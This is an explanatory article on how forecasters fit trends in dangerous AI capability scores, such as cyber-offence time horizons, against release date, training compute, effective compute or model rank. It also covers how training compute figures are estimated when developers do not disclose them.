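# Release date, training compute or model rank: choosing the horizontal axis for dangerous capability trends

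## What a capability trend is and what can go on its horizontal axis

A capability trend is a line or curve that a forecaster fits to the test scores of successive AI models to estimate when a later model will reach a given score. Many of these tests measure abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. For these tests, the score of interest is a capability threshold, the level at which evaluators judge a model able to cause or enable the harm. The crossing date is the predicted date when the fitted trend reaches the threshold.

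Debate about such forecasts tends to focus on the vertical axis, meaning what the test measures and where the threshold should be. The horizontal axis gets less attention. Forecasters usually plot models by release date, but they can also use training compute, training compute adjusted for better methods, or the models' rank. The choice affects the slope of the trend and determines what else a forecaster must assume to get a date from it.

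### The parts of one plot

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks hacking skill in this way. Its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* bases its plot on self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The length of each task is the time a human expert would need for it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. The longest task is 12 hours.

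The vertical axis shows a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model with a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI expects it to succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in the set. The estimate assumes a token budget of 2.5 million, which caps how much text the model may process or produce per task (a token is a word or a piece of one). The 16 minutes is the expert's working time, and models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they can do.

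The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had people and models attempt the same 170 tasks, and then fitted a curve for each model:

probability of success = σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) )

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, and in the data of Kwa and colleagues it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

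Each model then becomes one point, placed by its horizon and its release date, which Kwa and colleagues take to be the day the developer first announced the model. AISI fits an exponential curve to the record-setting models, those that score higher than every model before them. A trend fitted only to these models is a frontier trend. On a logarithmic vertical axis, an exponential curve is a straight line, and its slope can be expressed as a doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon doubles. AISI's February 2026 estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months.

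AISI does not give the last two parts, the threshold and the crossing date. It says its evidence does not settle when AI will reach any particular threshold. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which contains an earlier version of the plot, AISI asks readers not to treat it as a forecast. Kwa and colleagues gave both parts. They chose a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, as the threshold, partly because they could not rule out that a system at that level would be capable of catastrophic harm. Their regression of log horizon on release date gave a doubling time of 207 days and a central crossing date in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

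A reader can check this roughly by hand. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Reaching 167 hours requires a 91-fold increase, or six and a half doublings. At 207 days each, those doublings take 3.7 years and end in late 2028. The published date is later because the forecast follows the fitted line, and o3 was above that line.

The same arithmetic explains why getting the slope right matters more than getting any single point right. If every horizon in the data were ten times too long, correcting the error would add 3.3 doublings and delay the projected date of reaching a threshold by just under two years. An error in the slope shifts that date more the further away the threshold is. Kwa and colleagues are also more confident in the slope than in any one model's score, since a batch of unusually easy tasks raises all the models' scores together.

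The 167-hour threshold in this example is far beyond the range of the test. In May 2026 METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running table of results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were describing the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Whatever the horizontal axis, a forecaster who extends a line to 167 hours is therefore extrapolating beyond what the test can reliably measure, as well as beyond the existing data on that axis.

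### Four candidates for the horizontal axis

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week, and in practice longer, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

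In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training covers everything after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training process reinforces what worked. Published compute figures often cover only pre-training. Inference compute is separate from training compute and is what a model uses when someone runs it, including for long reasoning and repeated attempts. These distinctions matter for any compute axis because recent improvements come increasingly from post-training and greater use of inference compute, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*.

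Over time, developers also need less compute to reach the same level of ability, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the factor by which the compute needed has fallen since a reference year. If developers today need a tenth of the compute they needed in the reference year to reach the same ability, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP today counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

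A forecaster who uses model rank instead of an input puts the models in order and plots each one's dangerous-capability score against its position. The models can be ordered by release date or by general ability, using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.

| Horizontal axis | What it measures | Who can know it | Further forecast needed to get a date |
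|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | The day the developer announced the model | Anyone | None |
| Training compute | Total FLOP used in training | The developer; outsiders must often estimate | When someone will train a model with that much compute |
| Effective compute | Training compute times a factor for algorithmic progress | Nobody directly, since the factor is always an estimate; developers have the best evidence | Future growth of compute and of the algorithmic factor |
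| Model rank | Place in the release sequence or in an ordering by general ability | Anyone with a list of releases or a set of benchmark scores | How often new models will appear, or how fast general ability will rise |

The last column shows the main difference between the axes. A line fitted against release date reaches the threshold at a date. On any other axis, it reaches the threshold at a crossing level, which is an amount of some input or a position in an order. For example, a fit against training compute might reach a threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP. To turn that into a date, the forecaster also has to forecast when a developer will train a model with that much compute, and the error in this second forecast adds to the error in the first.

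The date axis needs one step fewer, but it assumes that whatever drove scores up in the past will continue at the same pace. On the other axes, part of that assumption becomes a separate forecast, which readers can dispute on its own. A crossing level is also sometimes exactly what the user needs. Heim and Koessler point out that developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it. A company planning a particular run can therefore compare the run's compute with the crossing level without forecasting a date.

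### The growth identity

One equation connects the date axis with the two compute axes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive it for the time horizon. They write *Y* for the horizon, *C* for training compute and *A* for the algorithmic factor, and they assume that the horizon depends on effective compute alone, so that *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*) for some smooth function *F*. Since *A* and *C* enter only as a product, a 1% rise in either has the same effect on the horizon. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time then gives, in yearly terms:

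yearly gain in log *Y* = γ × (yearly growth of log *C* + yearly growth of log *A*)

With logarithms to base 10, all these quantities count factors of ten. The left side is the slope of the trend against release date. The multiplier γ is the gain in log score per tenfold increase in compute with the algorithms held fixed. Whitfill and colleagues looked for it in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. In both families, log horizon rose roughly in a straight line with log compute and levelled off somewhat at the top. A series of record-setting models does not isolate γ, because the later models have better algorithms as well as more compute. The first term in the bracket is the growth of training runs, which Heim and Koessler put at about four times a year since 2010, or 0.60 in log units. The second is algorithmic progress, which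 nobody observes directly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 3.5 times a year, or 0.54.

Fitting scores against dates gives only the product on the right side. The doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found amounts to a yearly gain of 0.53, or a factor of 3.4. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, γ has to be 0.46, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by 2.9. With compute still growing fourfold, γ is 0.68 and the multiplier is 4.8 if algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, and the multiplier is 2.1 if they improve tenfold. All these combinations produce the same line against release date and predict the same crossing date as long as both growth rates hold. Their predictions differ if either rate changes, for instance because investment in compute slows down.

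The identity also converts a crossing level into a crossing date. At a γ of 0.46, the 91-fold rise from o3's horizon to one working month requires about 17,000 times as much effective compute. If training compute quadruples every year and algorithms don't improve, that takes seven years. If algorithms also improve 3.5-fold a year, it takes 3.7 years, which necessarily matches the hand calculation from the doubling time. The crossing level is the same in both cases, so the difference of more than three years comes entirely from the forecast of algorithmic progress.

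How much each term contributes to a trend is unsettled, and outsiders are poorly placed to work it out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), summarizes METR as concluding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. A series of dated ECI scores can support the first conclusion, which concerns the left side of the identity, but cannot establish the second, which concerns causes on the right side, probably in large part the algorithmic term. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

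The identity has no separate term for post-training or inference compute, so any gain from those ends up in *A* or distorts γ. It gives a straight line only if γ stays constant, which requires *F* to be a power law. It suits scores without a ceiling, such as a time horizon. A percentage cannot grow exponentially for long, so forecasters have to transform it first, e.g. into log-odds.

### Who uses the forecasts

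AI developers are one group of users. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Kwa and colleagues note that many developers have committed to basing their precautions on measured capabilities. Precautions such as stronger security take time to build, so a company with such commitments has reason to want an estimate of the crossing date well in advance. Government institutes have a similar interest on behalf of the public. AISI tracks the pace of cyber progress to inform government preparations, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to businesses.

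Regulators have mostly used fixed levels. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶. Both figures are points on the training-compute axis that stand in for a level of capability, but the capability at a given point rises as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has about 12 times the effective compute of a same-sized run two years earlier. Heim and Koessler accept this as a reason to lower such thresholds over time, but they also see reasons to raise them, such as the possibility that models above the threshold turn out to pose little risk.

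## Fitting the trend against release date

To plot scores against dates, a forecaster has to decide which date to give each model, which models to include, where the window starts, what curve to fit and how to test it. None of these decisions requires estimating anything hidden, which is much of the appeal of using release dates. But in published series they move the crossing date by a few weeks to a few years.

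### Which date a model gets

A developer finishes training a model, lets its own staff use it, and then announces or releases it. An outside evaluator may test it before or after that. Each event has its own date. The announcement date is the easiest to look up, but even public records contain discrepancies. For example, Epoch AI's ECI data lists a release date of 25 January 2024 for a model labelled "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)". This discrepancy does not matter there because the model set no record.

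If the lag between the end of training and release is the same for every model, the choice between those two dates hardly matters, because the slope is the same and the crossing date moves only by the lag. A changing lag distorts the slope. Suppose that over two years developers cut the lag from six months to two. The models' training dates then span 24 months but their release dates span only 20, so the trend against release date looks 1.2 times as steep, and a true doubling time of 5.6 months appears as 4.7. A lengthening lag makes the trend look shallower and can hide an acceleration.

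Outsiders rarely know the lag between a model's first internal use and its release, but METR has compared public models with those companies were using internally in February and March 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the public frontier at an 80% time horizon of about 1.5 hours and judged that the internal frontier was likely at 3 to 4 hours, a gap of 1 to 1.4 doublings. AISI calculates that time horizons on METR's software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, so the internal models were roughly four to six months ahead. While forecasters need the release date to estimate when outsiders could misuse a model, estimating when a company must have its security in place requires the date of first internal use, which on these figures comes several months earlier.

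Some models never get a public release date. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it publicly. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models omits it, while AISI, which tested it before deployment, includes it in its cyber series. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the ECI, which uses internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. On that scale, Anthropic's trend line through eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). If Anthropic had announced the same model in September, it would have fallen on the line.

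Later unreleased models had a similar influence on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which plotted some of them alongside public models. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos Preview being a single step up, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The internal models are hard to reconcile with that reading, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Their dates are less certain than those of public models. The forum commenter dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and took them to be different checkpoints (saved versions) of the same pre-trained models. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year, or nearly six at the earlier pace of about 15.

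The same problem arises when an improved checkpoint keeps the model's name. After AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, it received a newer version. This version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Plotting the newer version's score at the April announcement date puts the point too far to the left and makes the trend too steep.

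### Which models to include

The usual rule keeps only record-setting models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares it with three alternatives. The first keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The second assigns each calendar day the best score available by then. The third also assigns a score to each day, but interpolates linearly between records.

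Epoch AI added the interpolated version because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The best available score is on average three months old if a new record-setter appears every six months, and about two weeks old if one appears every month. Moving from six-month to one-month gaps therefore adds about two and a half months of apparent progress, even if the underlying pace stays the same. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 ECI points a year for recent models, that is about three points.

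Epoch AI applied the four rules to four measures of ability and reached the same broad conclusions under each rule. The ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all began rising faster around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in the trend. The other three measures mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to dangerous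 capabilities that are harder to grade. Finding a software vulnerability is much more like the tasks in these measures than planning laboratory work is.

The record-setting rule has weaknesses that Epoch AI's robustness check does not remove. It counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3-pro counts as a record-setter because it scored 147.5 against o3's 147.1, although the 90% interval for each model contains the other's score. The rule also ignores stalls, because months without a new record add no points to the fit and so cannot lower its slope. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model had beaten it when Epoch AI downloaded the scores on 1 September. By then the fitted line had risen to about 165.

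A related problem arose with Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Its score was one point above Anthropic's old trend line, within the ordinary scatter, so it was not evidence of a faster trend. But Mythos Preview had already scored higher, so Opus 4.7 did not set a record and had no direct effect on Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration.

### Where the window starts

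Anthropic made that estimate by fitting one slope before a chosen breakpoint and another after it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The earlier slope is nearly the same in both fits, but the later one more than doubles because in the second fit it covers only the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Over so short a period, the announcement date has a large effect on the slope. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

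Longer series are steadier, but they average over periods in which the trend may differ. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured offensive cyber skill with METR's method, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, or 5.7 months since 2024. The 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in early 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. That is 8.5 doublings in seven years, or one every 9.9 months, so the endpoints alone give nearly the same doubling time as the full series.

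Kwa and colleagues used a one-month threshold of 167 hours for software, which is 5.8 doublings from three hours. The trend reaches that threshold in late 2028 if each doubling takes 5.7 months, and in late 2030 if each takes 9.8 months. Both dates come from the same measurements. The shorter window is the better guide if the change in 2024 was lasting, and the longer one is better if it was a temporary burst. Lyptus also found that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The crossing date for attackers who run their own copies is therefore likely to be later than the frontier trend gives.

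AISI's estimates of cyber progress changed even faster. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon since late 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take a 30-fold increase, or 4.9 doublings. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release, the horizon would reach eight hours around the start of 2029 at the November rate, or in September 2027 at the February rate.

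In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. AISI's suite contains six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, both within AISI's fixed token budget. If those six tasks are typical of their length, models reached the eight-hour mark less than seven months after Sonnet 4.5, and both extrapolations were far too slow. AISI considers it unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

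| Series | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, estimated November 2025 | Not stated | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, cyber, estimated February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, cyber | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, cyber | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview |

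The series agree fairly well for the recent period, with doubling times between four and six months. They are not fully independent, since all use METR's method and test many of the same models. An earlier cyber study, published by Peters in mid-2025, also found a doubling time of about five months. Peters lists its limits: each model got one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

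### Choosing a curve and testing it

Most forecasters fit a straight line to the score, or to its logarithm if the score is a time horizon. Epoch AI tried eight shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data, measured how well the curve predicted later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

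Across the three measures that sped up, a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But on each measure taken alone, several curves that steepen continuously also did well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The data are good enough to reject a single straight line, but not to distinguish a steeper straight line from a curve that keeps steepening. That distinction matters little for a threshold six months away but a great deal for one several years away, and a test on six-month predictions is weak evidence about the longer range.

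In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI chose the two straight lines and estimated gains of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. It also calculated a 90% band for the next record-setting model by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and adding the usual scatter around it. The band also gives a range of dates for reaching a given score. The central line reaches 165 in late August 2026, and the edges of the band reach it in late April and late November. This seven-month range is for a score only slightly above the highest in the data, and it assumes that the trend is straight and that it broke in 2024.

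AISI recalculated its February doubling time of 4.7 months, leaving out one model at a time. The results ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the estimate. This range would put the eight-hour date in the example above between June and October 2027. But leaving out one model at a time cannot reveal an error that affects many models together, such as a poor choice of long tasks. AISI had only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, and a larger set of tasks might prove harder or easier for AI. The next two models departed from the trend even though it had passed this test.

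Changing the tasks can move the result more than dropping a model. When METR (2026) replaced its task suite and testing software in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, though the two sets of models mostly overlapped. The largest shift in AISI's test was 13%, so a forecaster who reports only the leave-one-out range will give too narrow an interval. It would be more informative to refit the trend with a different start date, a different rule for including models and, where one exists, a different set of tasks.

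### One industry trend or several company trends

OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-setting reasoning models behind Epoch AI's trend line of 14 points a year, so the industry trend in this period is largely OpenAI's. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running comment thread, that this explains much of the apparent pattern of acceleration. On this account, the industry's slope doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's did, and OpenAI then overtook its rivals and became the frontier. Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025. It had started somewhat higher than OpenAI's, so after doubling it was the steeper of the two, and Anthropic caught up and took over the frontier. The frontier as a whole has not doubled its pace twice, as it would have if the two accelerations had been successive stages of one process.

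Epoch AI's scores support the first half of this account. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored only 2.6 points more than GPT-4, released 14 months earlier. o1, released seven months after GPT-4o, scored 14 points more than GPT-4o. Anthropic's rate of improvement changed little. Its best models gained about 11 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and a least-squares line through its successive best scores from February 2024 to September 2025 rises 13 points a year.

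The second half is harder to see. Anthropic's best scores from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 rise by about 19 points a year, 1.4 times the earlier slope. Without Fable 5, they rise by 16 points a year, 1.2 times the earlier slope. The scores end in August 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5, and nostalgebraist calls the data sparse and noisy.

nostalgebraist was responding to METR's assessment, whose baseline period began in March 2024. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. If the rest of the industry had already sped up in 2024, a smaller figure is what one would expect, because the baseline then contains the earlier acceleration.

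The dispute is mainly about the cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. nostalgebraist asks why the cause should not simply be large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. But Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, many months before its trend steepened, so this explanation would hold only if the company scaled up such training later. dprkay takes a middle position and expects a substantial jump from Mythos Preview, followed by a moderate acceleration from using it internally. A line with a jump and a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits METR's data points quite well. The dates are compatible with all three explanations.

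The answer affects whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic would not have crossed it if progress were only 1.4 times as fast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepted both METR's doubling and its 80% share. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all think AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

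The industry trend is usually the right one for forecasting a crossing date, because the first company to reach the threshold creates the risk. But the industry frontier is the highest of several company lines, so its slope can change even when no company's pace does. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year and a rival five points behind gains 20. The rival takes the lead after ten months, and the frontier's slope then rises from 14 to 20 points a year. A forecaster who fitted only the industry frontier would not predict this increase. Fitting each company separately would show it, but each line would rest on far fewer data points.

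### The case for dates and the case against

The strongest practical argument for the date axis is that release dates are available even for models whose developers disclose nothing about training. A trend over time also reflects the combined effect of compute, algorithms, training data and post-training, so the forecaster doesn't need to estimate any of them. Dates have also done well in backtests against other axes. Irregular release lags make it unwise to predict a particular model to within a few months, but they mostly average out of the slope if the trend spans many models and several years.

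The main objection is that release dates do not explain why scores rise. Developers change something, and the plot does not show what. When two models appear well above the line, as in AISI's series, a forecaster cannot tell from the plot whether the next ones will be too. The plot also does not show whether investment or another input is slowing down.

A more specific weakness is that release dates depend on developers' release practices, and the resulting errors may stop averaging out near a capability threshold. Developers have most reason to delay or withhold a model when it looks dangerous, so the models closest to the threshold are the most likely to be missing from public data. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the model that did best on AISI's longest cyber tasks. If more developers do the same, a trend fitted to public releases will flatten near the threshold, and its crossing date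 will fall after a company has already begun using a model with the dangerous ability internally.

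## Finding training compute figures and fitting the trend against them

A plot of scores against release date doesn't show what raised the scores. Developers buy and plan training compute, so plotting scores against it tests one possible cause directly. Nearly every model has a public release date, but few leading developers publish compute figures. Forecasters mostly use outside estimates, whose errors are large enough to change the slope of the trend.

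### Who publishes the figures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, gave the compute used in the final training run. OpenAI and Anthropic met none of the nine criteria on compute, and Google and xAI met one each. AI21 Labs had reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its 2024 model but gave no figure in 2025. The developers of the models that probably used the most compute disclosed the least about it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) notes that developers of recent US models have not reported training compute directly.

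Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The list contains 33 models and ends in mid-2025. Few of the compute figures come from developers.

| Basis of the figure | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Number of parameters and amount of training data | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Hardware, training time or cost | 5 | GPT-4, Grok-3 |
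| Benchmark scores | 7 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| Several clues combined, or comparison with a related model | 5 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Claude Opus 4 |
| No figure | 8 | o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

So one model has a reported figure, 24 have a third-party estimate and eight have neither. Three of the eight generate video, but the others include some of the strongest language models of their time. The list also ends before the models that departed from AISI's cyber trend in April 2026.

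An Epoch AI overview that links to data from July 2026 still lists xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either growth slowed or developers did not disclose the larger runs, and an outsider cannot tell which.

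Regulation does little to supply the missing figures. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Annex XI of the Act also requires developers to document their training compute and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Neither duty makes the figure public. The summary that developers must publish covers training data, and outsiders can at most infer from the Commission's list of models with systemic risk that a model is probably above 10²⁵ FLOP.

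In the United States, reports under the revoked 2023 executive order went to the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers must publish a report when they deploy such a model, but the report need not state the model's training compute.

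A forecaster can still use these laws to get a lower bound on the training compute of a model they cover. The number of such models should grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates to a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. However, a lower bound alone gives the forecaster little information about where to plot any one of these models.

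### Estimating a training run

There are two main ways to calculate training compute from other facts. One counts the operations that the training procedure requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the figure in Epoch AI's list.

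For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With about 15 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total would give a figure 18 times too high.

Many developers don't disclose these inputs. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a web summary of the same survey, six of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, met none of the criteria on basic model information, which include model size. Only five companies disclosed how much data they used. Four of those five release their models' weights, so anyone can count the parameters.

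For the other models, an estimator can start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. The rest is lost to memory limits and delays in moving data between chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30% to 50%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where possible, because the utilisation figure is usually an assumption.

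GPT-4 shows how the calculation works. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that suggest OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 95 days and 33% utilisation, the result is:

25,000 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

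That matches Epoch AI's figure. Varying the duration from 90 to 100 days and utilisation from 30% to 50% gives a range of 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This range is narrow, but it assumes the leak is accurate.

Sometimes training compute can only be estimated from what a developer spent. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI infers between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public, and Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of that spending, so a company's compute budget is a poor guide to the size of its latest model.

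When even these clues are missing, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question. It takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

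The methods can give very different estimates for the same model, as they do for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's list gives it 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its benchmark scores. A separate Epoch AI analysis of OpenAI's spending estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision normally used for training. The low ends of both ranges with 30% utilisation give about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the high ends with 50% give 7 × 10²⁶, and a middle case is around 2.7 × 10²⁶. Even the lowest of these exceeds the benchmark-based figure. We would expect this if GPT-4.5 performed worse than its compute would suggest, since the benchmark method assumes that no model does.

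Epoch AI gives each record in the database a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative record because the information about its hardware is second-hand. A factor of 31 gives a range of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is far wider than the range from the hardware calculation above, although it also has to cover the chance that the leak was wrong.

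### A stronger model with less compute

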